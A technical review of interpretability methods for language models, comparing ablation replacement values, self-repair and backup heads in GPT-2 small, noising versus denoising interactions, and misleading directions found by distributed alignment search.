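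Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. They included a matched prompt, the same sentence with different names. The table's middle column gives, for the median component, the damage done by the best constant as a share of the damage done by each method. The last column gives the correlation between each method's ranking of components and the ranking from matched prompts.

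| Replacement | Best constant's damage as a share of this method's | Correlation with matched-prompt ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, almost nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. Even mean ablation did three times as much damage as the best constant. Values from a matched prompt did only slightly more, which helps explain why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend them. But matched prompts take ingenuity to write, and for some behaviours there may be no suitable ones. They also leave some information in place, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original.

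The choice of replacement can also change where a behaviour appears to be located. Earlier researchers looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, by adding random noise to the tokens that name the subject and then restoring the original activations in one part of the network at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model may still answer correctly with slightly less noise. Li and Janson instead replaced the subject's tokens with a trained constant.

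With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the best result for any five attention layers with noise was 20.2%. For groups of layers centred on 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant gives a much sharper map, with large recovery from a few layers and little from the rest. A sharper map is more useful if it is right, but the experiment can't show that this one is right because nobody knows independently where GPT-2 XL stores facts.

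Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation does not always find a neutral value. If a component normally sends a strong and exact signal, every possible constant may affect the later layers as a specific signal would. The search could also find a constant that makes the rest of the network do the task in a way it normally doesn't. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complicated tasks, because having many spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity.

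### Later tests of optimal ablation

Other researchers have since tested optimal ablation as a tool for finding circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers leave it intact, replace everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. A harmful replacement can therefore make a good circuit fail the test.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found no advantage for optimal constants over plain means in their benchmark, *MIB*. They scored each circuit by how far its behaviour departed from the full model's, with 0 being perfect. For GPT-2 small on the names task, one standard search method scored 0.03 with matched prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. The pattern was similar elsewhere in the benchmark, though the gaps were often smaller.

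The comparison was not quite fair to optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues scored every circuit with matched prompts, which favours circuits found with matched prompts. To save computing time, they also trained the constants before searching for the circuit, whereas Li and Janson adjust both together. The order was slightly different in a model trained to contain a known circuit: matched prompts scored 0.73, optimal constants 0.77 and means 0.78. A score of 1 would indicate that the method separated the real connections from the others perfectly. This test is better because the right answer is known, but the differences are small and the optimal constants again did no better than the means.

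Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. Zhang and colleagues took a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand and replaced the output of every attention head outside it. With optimal constants as the replacements, the circuit agreed with the model on practically every sentence the model got right, but it made the same mistake in only 10.0% of the sentences the model got wrong. Mean ablation reproduced 15.2% of the mistakes. Using values from other prompts reproduced 40.6%, but agreement on the sentences the model got right fell to 91.2%.

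On this task, then, the circuit did the job better with optimal constants than the full model does. This is a problem for anyone who wants to explain the model, because the cause of its mistakes must lie partly in the heads that the constants replaced. The method may be at fault, since it picks constants that work well on average, and the model gets more than 99% of the sentences right, so the average contains little about its mistakes. On a second task, completing the documentation of Python functions, a different model was wrong about a third of the time. In the circuit that researchers had found by hand for this task, optimal constants reproduced 42.5% of the mistakes, against 35.8% for means and 38.9% for values from other prompts. In two of the three circuits that Zhang and colleagues found automatically, however, optimal constants reproduced the fewest mistakes.

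### What averages and borrowed values leave unsolved

A mean may be a state that no input produces. Suppose that a component writes −1 on half of all inputs and +1 on the other half, and that a later component depends only on the size of that number and stops working if the size is below 1. The size is always 1, so the later component gets no information about the input from it. The mean is 0, so mean ablation shuts the later component down. This is the same error that zero ablation produced with the registers, and using the component's value from another input would avoid it. Li and Janson point out that the mean is a reasonable stand-in when the rest of the network responds roughly in proportion to the component's output. Most networks don't respond this way, and the mean can then be an arbitrarily bad choice.

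The mean also depends on the inputs used to compute it. Kousar and Zia repeated part of their study with larger images. The average content effect was +0.23 points when they recomputed the blocks' means on those images, but −0.005 when they reused the means from the smaller images. The outdated means added an irrelevant shift to both the ablation and its null, which hid the difference between them.

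Averaging can fail to remove the information. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each position in the sentence, but their sentences had different lengths. At the last position of the longest sentence, no other sentence contributes to the mean, so the mean is that sentence's own activation. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest sentence.

A value borrowed from another input is one the component does produce, but it may conflict with the other activations in the network. If an experimenter takes one head's output from a sentence about Alice and puts it into the sentence about John and Mary, the later layers receive a mixture that no sentence would produce. Li and Janson illustrate the problem with a network that has two possible inputs, each with its own answer, and a single component that distinguishes them. If the component's information were removed,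 the best prediction would give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the network gives the wrong answer a probability of one and the loss is infinite.

Borrowed values also change a component's output more than means do. If the output varies around its mean with variance σ², replacing it with the mean typically moves it by σ. The difference between two independent outputs has variance 2σ², so replacing one with the other typically moves it by √2 σ, about 1.4 times as far. This fits Kousar and Zia's results on MambaVision-T, where borrowed values did significantly more damage than means in seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less in none. The two kinds of replacement ranked the blocks almost identically, as one would expect if both mainly measured how fragile the network is at each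 block.

Li and Janson argue that hardly any intervention can keep a network in states it normally visits. The value of one neuron is nearly predictable from the others in its layer, so changing it alone almost always creates a combination that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds departures from normal states across a wide range of methods. Some are harmless because the later layers respond as they would to an ordinary state, but a departure that is harmless for one claim about the network can invalidate another. According to research cited in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), patching effects depend more on the state of the rest of the network when the patched value is further from the original.

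Another approach is to give the network a real "off" value. Some networks are trained with dropout, which sets random components to zero so that the network learns to function without them. Zero then means that a component is providing no information, and zero ablation measures the effect of losing that information. But retraining a network this way changes the network being studied. Li and Janson add that dropout encourages components to duplicate each other's functions, which makes the behaviour harder to locate.

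The choice of replacement does not always change the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads in GPT-2 small that take over when others fail, and the ranking changed little whether the replacement was zero, the mean, a borrowed value or random noise. When results seem to differ, the difference may not be real. In a study of grammatical agreement, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports an effect that appeared with borrowed values but not reliably with zeros or means. A direct comparison of the methods found no significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Zeroing had cut the circuits' accuracy to between 0.33 and 0.51, which left little to measure and could easily have hidden an effect on its own.

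## When other components take over or depend on the one removed

An ablation leaves every other component in place, so its result depends on how the others respond, even if the replacement value itself does no damage. For example, two small networks might each have components A and B that output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. One network outputs the larger of A's and B's values, and the other outputs the smaller.

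| State of A and B | Output if the network takes the larger | Output if the network takes the smaller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both clean | 1 | 1 |
| A corrupted, B clean (A noised) | 1 | 0 |
| A clean, B corrupted (A denoised) | 1 | 0 |
| Both corrupted | 0 | 0 |

When the network takes the larger value, noising A changes nothing, because B still supplies a 1, but denoising A restores the output completely. When it takes the smaller value, noising A destroys the output and denoising A achieves nothing. A behaves identically in both networks. The difference between the two experiments is the interaction:

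interaction = effect of noising A − effect of denoising A

The interaction is 0 − 1 = −1 if the network takes the larger value and 1 − 0 = +1 if it takes the smaller. An interaction of zero would mean that A's effect did not depend on the state of B.

When values are 0 or 1, taking the larger is the logical operation OR and taking the smaller is AND. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that denoising finds every part of an OR circuit and noising finds every part of an AND circuit. An experimenter looking for a mechanism doesn't know which kind to expect, and a real network can contain both. Ablation leaves the rest of the network in its clean state, whatever the replacement value, so it misses the parts of an OR circuit just as noising does.

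### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This task, the same one on which Li and Janson compared replacement values, is called indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56.

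A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure through 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Nine of them (the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads) detect that "John" has appeared before. Four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject, carry this information to the last position and steer later heads away from "John". Three name mover heads, L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9), L9H6 and L10H0, then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction. Two negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, which may reduce confident mistakes.

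Evidence besides ablation also supports the claim that name movers copy names. Wang and colleagues calculated what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Yet when they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

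Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers as a group and found that other heads then wrote the correct name. They picked the eight with the largest direct influence on the output after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Four behaved much like the originals. The other four varied, and two of them copied both names equally. The backup heads had contributed little in the intact model, and only the group ablation revealed them.

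They then tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit had no missing parts, removing them should affect both equally. The results were close when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and made no obvious sense.

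A backup head can be active before the main heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes one that gave 29% of its attention to the right name in the intact model and directly added 0.07 to the logit difference. After the main name movers were removed, it added 0.21.

### How much later layers repair

Researchers call this partial recovery self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout caused it, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family trained without dropout. Dropout may still encourage self-repair, but it isn't required.

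McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how far that logit falls after the ablation, including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers.

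They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation can also break later layers. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. When the ablated layer was near the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss.

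Some of this recovery came from MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit, and lower it less when the attention layers have stopped promoting it. This makes ablation results harder to interpret. Suppose a component adds 10 to a logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 7. Ablating the component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 3, which is the net difference the component made in the intact network. The logit also falls by 3 if the later layer is a backup that contributes nothing while the component works and adds 7 only when it fails. In that case, the ablation shows only 3 of the 10 that the component contributed in the intact network.

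Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They measured

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If ablating a head removes its direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found some self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it varied so much from token to token that they doubted a single mechanism could explain it. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

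Part of the repair came from normalisation, which is not a backup for any particular component. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation then magnifies what is left. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, one head supplies 0.5 of it, and normalisation magnifies the rest by 2% when that head is removed. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

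Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere they give the figure as up to 30% of the self-repair, which is a different ratio, and they treat it only as a rough indication. The clearest evidence comes from the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation could respond to the loss of a head. Zeroing a head there sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been increasing that logit.

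They also traced some of the repair to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most to the loss of a particular head made up for at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many such neurons had been reducing support for the right answer, and reduced it less after the head was removed. The neurons that contributed most to the repair varied between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

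Rushing and Nanda speculate that self-repair arises because each layer refines the current guess at the next token. A head that could move a name would then not do so if an earlier head already had. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names too. However, induction heads and previous-token heads did not seem to have backups, which counts against this idea.

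### Backups or brakes

Removing a signal gradually can distinguish a backup from a brake. A backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing until the loss reaches some threshold, while a brake should ease off in proportion to the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tried this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model they identified one or two neurons that carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of its preference for the right verdict.

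They then set these neurons to a series of values, which they call doses. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Over this range, they modelled the contribution of each later unit as a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose.

A unit with a negative slope becomes more helpful as the original signal weakens. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines, fitted at +1, 0 and −1, also predicted the contributions at the half doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Another smooth curve might fit equally well, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, but the contributions do not appear to switch on or off abruptly.

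Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test on the names task in GPT-2 small followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition that existed before the ablation. The evidence is narrower than that, since the main experiments covered one kind of question and the answer at one token. The researchers also selected the later units because their outputs promoted or suppressed words to do with truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other units.

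Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two results are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the values of one or two neurons, which need not shrink the residual stream, whereas replacing a whole head's output usually does.

### Splitting a component's effect in two

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn the interaction from the two-component networks into a measurement for any component. They borrow it from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Let Y(component, prompt) be the output when the component has its clean or corrupted value and the network runs on the clean or corrupted prompt. Then

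NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean)

PIE = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

INT = NIE − PIE, so NIE = PIE + INT.

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the damage from noising the component. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the improvement from denoising it. The interaction effect (INT) is how much more the component contributes on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one, and it is negative if the component contributes less.

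Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat PIE as the component's own effect and INT as something that noising mixes in. This is a convention. One could equally start from NIE and say that denoising leaves the interaction out, because a network running on a corrupted prompt is no more neutral than one running on a clean prompt.

They measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the names task. In each pair, the corrupted prompt repeated the original sentence with three unrelated names. The table gives results in logits for nine of the heads, with ranks running from most helpful to most harmful.

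| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
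| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Denoising L9H9 alone raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than denoising any other head does. Noising it lowers the difference by only 0.294 (2.575 − 2.281), which ranks it twelfth. Noising L9H6, a name mover, improves the model's performance, so an experimenter who relied on noising would list it among the most harmful heads.

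On this task, other components more than make up for the loss of L9H6, so it is also a counterexample to the common reassurance that important components remain detectable despite self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that if a component raises a logit by X and backups restore 0.7X, the component will usually remain visible because 0.3X is still a relatively large effect. Rushing and Nanda similarly expect partial repair to leave most important components identifiable, though they warn that repair can sometimes be complete or excessive.

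L9H0 falls to rank 128 even though its effect changes by only 0.1, from 0.076 to −0.024. The fall is so large because dozens of heads have effects close to zero.

Ranking heads by PIE leads to the opposite mistakes. L8H6 ranks first by NIE but 133rd by PIE. Restoring it in the corrupted sentence has no effect, just as denoising A had none in the AND network, because that sentence has no repeated name to avoid and no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. All nine heads that detect the repeated name are in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is by PIE.

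How far the two rankings disagree depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction is zero if either the component or the rest of the network does not change between the two prompts, or if their effects on the output add up. It can be large when both change a lot and later layers respond nonlinearly. For instance, if the output were the component's value multiplied by a value from elsewhere in the network, the interaction would be the product of the changes in those two values.

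The rank correlation between NIE and PIE was 0.996 on a grammar task whose two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the names task in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated ones. In GPT-2 medium with unrelated names, it was 0.15. The lowest value was 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on a task where the model has to give a later year, with prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17".

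Choosing nearly identical prompts makes the rankings agree, but it hides the heads that detect a repeated name. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. These include L5H5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names.

### Groups of heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also replaced the outputs of all 26 circuit heads together, which lowered the logit difference by an average of 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by an average of only 3.68, and this larger ablation lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

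Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads normally help. But ablating them after the circuit had been ablated raised the logit difference by 1.08, because without the circuit they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. Removing them therefore undid part of the damage from ablating the circuit, much as a second lesion did in Sprague's cats.

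The 4.75 drop in logit difference is larger than the model's whole average preference for the right name, so it can't be the circuit's share of that preference. Only attention heads move information between positions, so replacing all 144 should leave the last position with no information about either name and a logit difference of about zero. Ablating just the circuit takes the difference well below zero. Part of the drop is therefore a new preference for the wrong name, caused by the ablation.

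Group ablation also tests whether backup heads take over. If a head does, noising it should lower task performance more once the name movers are removed. For three of the four backups that behave like name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0), the drop changed by less than 0.02. For the fourth, L10H6, it grew by 0.10. Two of the less typical backups changed more. The drop from noising L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming performance (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

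A head that Wang and colleagues had not classed as a backup changed even more. The negative name mover L10H7 went from −1.25 to +0.27 when the name movers were removed, a change of about 1.5. The changes in all eight backup heads add up to only about 1.1. The effects of single heads don't add up exactly, so this comparison is rough, but it fits the view of Ahmad and colleagues that self-repair consists largely of reduced suppression.

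Wang and colleagues may still be right about the three heads despite this result. They selected backups by how strongly each head wrote the right name after the ablation, not by how much its contribution had grown. They also used average values as replacements, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from other prompts. The result does show that a negative INT cannot identify a backup. A negative INT indicates that a head matters less when the rest of the network is clean, but not which other heads are responsible.

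A group can also matter more than its members suggest, as it did in MambaVision. On the task about years in GPT-2 small, ablating one early MLP layer reduced performance by 0.374 and ablating the next reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Testing groups could reveal such effects, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and far too many larger groups to test them all. Wang and colleagues could choose a useful group because they already had an idea of what the name movers did.

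### When patching and ablation disagree without any repair

A component can look vital under patching and dispensable under ablation even if no other component reacts. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves this for a simplified network that chooses between two answers by the sign of a score:

score = constant + contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + …

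Patching a component copies its contribution from a donor input to a receiver input, so the score changes by

contribution on the donor − contribution on the receiver.

Ablating the component deletes its contribution, so the score changes by

− contribution on the receiver.

The theorem compares patching with deletion, not with replacement by an average. It assumes that each component adds to the residual stream along a fixed direction, that deleting one leaves the others unchanged, and that the final score is a linear function of the stream.

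Suppose there are two components and the constant is zero. Each component contributes −½ on the receiver and +1 on the donor, so the receiver's score is −1 and the donor's is +2. Patching either component into the receiver raises its score to +½, which flips the answer. Ablating either one raises the score only to −½, which doesn't. Either component is therefore sufficient to flip the answer, but neither is necessary for the original one. Patching a component that contributes the same amount on both inputs, like the constant component in the earlier toy network, changes nothing, but ablating it can flip the answer.

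The contributions in this network add up, so noising and denoising agree perfectly. INT is zero, and the network has no backups or brakes. A strong patching result alongside a weak ablation result is therefore not by itself evidence of self-repair.

The paper also reports tests for the disagreement in small trained transformers. Each prompt listed keys with their values, and the network had to return the value of one key. A marker indicated whether the prompt gave that key plainly or in a substitution code. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP layer flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the same layer's weights left 57% of the answers correct.

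In a real transformer, deleting a head changes the input to the MLP layer after it, which violates the assumption that the other components stay the same. In another of the trained networks, deleting one head made the network decode plain keys as if they were coded on 93% of the test prompts that had them, though it still handled coded keys correctly. When the experimenter also ablated the MLP layer in the same block, the network handled plain keys correctly but read coded keys literally on 97.7% of the prompts. Ablating the head alone suggests that it is needed for plain keys, while ablating both suggests that the head and the MLP layer together are needed for coded keys.

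### Missed components and inflated credit

The names task shows both kinds of error in one network. The table gives the sum of the single-head effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured for each of two sets of heads. For comparison, the model's total preference for the right name averages about 3.6 logits.

| Heads | Sum of noising effects (NIE) | Sum of denoising effects (PIE) |
| --- | --- | --- |
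| The 3 name movers | 0.20 | 4.48 |
| The 13 heads that detect the repeated name and pass this on | 7.09 | 0.42 |

Noising almost entirely misses the name movers, and denoising almost entirely misses the heads they depend on. With either method, the effects of the heads it does find add up to more than the whole effect. Noising any head in a chain breaks the chain, so the same loss is counted once for every head in it. When several heads are redundant, denoising any one of them restores much of the answer, so the same recovery is counted several times. Adding up single-head effects, or reading one of them as a head's share of the behaviour, will therefore overstate the role of those heads.

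Ablation makes the same errors as noising, because both leave the rest of the network running on clean input. Deleting a component can also make it look important even though its contribution is the same for every input. Measuring direct effects on the network's output avoids missing a head just because a backup compensates for its removal. But it overstates the importance of a head whose output a later component partly cancels, and it misses a head that acts only through other components.

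Only inflated credit resembles a false localising sign. A missed component is more like a tumour that causes no symptoms, since the experimenter sees no deficit to explain. The inflated credit of L8H6 is harder to recognise as a mistake, because performance on the task does drop when this head is removed. But the experimenter would be wrong to conclude that L8H6 produces the name, since it only steers the name movers away from the wrong one.

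## When a patch works through a pathway the network does not normally use

Noising overstates L8H6's importance, but the network does use it for the task. A patch can also produce the expected answer through a component that normally contributes nothing. The risk is greatest when an experimenter patches only part of a component's activation, because this may create an activation that the component never produces.

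Researchers patch parts of components because one neuron often serves several purposes, and networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons. Many researchers think that a network stores a feature, such as whether a noun is plural, as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across neurons. To patch a direction v of length 1, the experimenter changes how much of the pattern an activation contains and leaves the rest alone:

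patched activation = a + (v · a′ − v · a) v,

where a is the activation in the run under study, a′ is the activation from the other run, and v · a is the amount of v in a.

### A direction with two unrelated halves

Patching along a direction can change the answer only if the activation along that direction differs between the two runs and can influence the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated components.

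Their example works with a component whose activation is just two numbers. The first number equals the network's input x, but no later component reads it. The second is always 0, although the output would change if it were anything else. The input also reaches the output by a route that bypasses the component, so

output = x + 2 × second number.

The component contributes nothing on any input. The table shows the result of patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

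| What the patch replaces | Component's activation | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both numbers | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (3, 2) | 5 |

The amount of the diagonal direction is 5/√2 in the run with x = 5 and 1/√2 in the run with x = 1. The patch therefore adds (2, 2), which is 4/√2 times the direction, and the output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The experimenter would expect the same result if the component carried the input to the output.

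The patch took the difference between the runs from the first number and its influence on the output from the second. The second number is a dormant pathway, a route that ordinary inputs never use but an intervention can activate. As with a false localising sign, the effect is real, but the inference about where the behaviour is located is wrong.

Real MLP layers can contain such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on anything later. The neurons still respond to whatever is in the stream, including information that passes from one attention head to another without going through the layer. A different activation pattern across the same neurons would write similar information to the stream if it occurred. Makelov and colleagues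 therefore expect a misleading direction in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

### Learning which direction to patch

An experimenter is unlikely to choose such a direction by hand, but an automatic search can find one. The best-known search method is distributed alignment search (DAS). Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) to find information that no single neuron holds.

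One of their examples is a small network that has to answer "true" only if two inputs, P and Q, are both 1. Its two neurons mix the inputs:

h₁ = 0.94P − 0.34Q

h₂ = 0.34P + 0.94Q.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose P = 0 and Q = 1, and the experimenter copies h₁ from a run in which both inputs are 1. If h₁ represented P, the answer should become "true". But h₁ rises only to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too small. The network mixes P and Q by rotating the pair 20 degrees. If the experimenter reverses the rotation, copies P from the other run and rotates again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer becomes "true".

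DAS learns the rotation. The experimenter proposes a variable that the network might compute and works out which answer the network should give if that variable came from a different input. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, with the network's weights fixed, until patching produces those answers. The simplest version, which *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) applies to grammar, learns a single direction v by minimising the average of

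−log(probability of the expected answer after patching v).

Researchers score the result with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the expected answer. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on a network that judged two pairs of symbols alike if both pairs contained identical symbols or both contained different ones. The learned directions corresponded to the two intermediate results, namely whether the symbols in each pair were identical.

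DAS minimises a quantity that depends only on the answer. In the two-number example, the diagonal direction gives the expected answer every time, so minimising that quantity would not rule it out.

### A learned direction in an idle layer

Makelov and colleagues tested DAS on the names task in GPT-2 small. In this task, the S-inhibition heads send a signal to the name movers through the residual stream at the last token. The signal indicates whether to avoid the first or the second name in the sentence. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

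They trained DAS to find the message in that MLP and, separately, in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. In the table, a 100% reduction in logit difference means the two names have equal logits on average, and a larger reduction means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
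| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference, although patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened that preference. Most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. The direction in the residual stream hardly needed its inert part. (No part of the stream is inert for every later component, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the name movers do not read.)

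Allowing DAS to patch 100 directions at once did not solve the problem. The effect in the MLP rose to 62%, but separating the inert parts from the rest and patching both reduced it to 17%.

They also trained DAS on an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were the usual size. They patched this MLP and added the resulting change in its output to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch there reflects the layer's position between the two groups of heads.

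The residual stream is a safer place to search than an MLP because everything that passes between layers at a given token position goes through the stream, while information can bypass an MLP. Makelov and colleagues also checked which components wrote to the direction they learned in the residual stream, and only the output of the S-inhibition heads differed between the two name orders.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

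Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". The group, which includes the inventors of DAS, regards these directions as facts about how networks represent information and thinks a good method should be able to find them.

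They argue that a correct direction can fail the test of removing its inert part. Suppose we count the bypass in the two-number example as a third number. The activation is then (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the input, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), has an inert part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), whose two effects on the output cancel. Patching only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

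This objection is weaker than it looks, because the figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the remaining part at its length of about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to 1. Patching the rescaled direction gives 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling makes the problem worse. But the rescaled test doesn't work in this network either, because it gives 5 for the misleading diagonal too. The output is a single number, so removing the inert part of either direction leaves the same direction. In GPT-2 small, the MLP can affect the stream in up to 768 independent directions, and the test can separate good directions from bad ones.

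There is a deeper disagreement about what counts as the network's mechanism. The idle component's activation (x, 0) can also be written as the sum of (x/2, x/2), which adds x to the output, and (x/2, −x/2), which subtracts x. So we can say either that the component does nothing, or that it transmits the input twice with opposite signs and the patch changes only one of the two signals. No experiment on this network could decide between these descriptions.

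Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy example. They think cancellation is the less likely explanation in GPT-2, since nearly every MLP layer along the route would need strong signals that almost exactly cancel. The random-weights result is their best evidence, because training cannot have produced a cancellation there.

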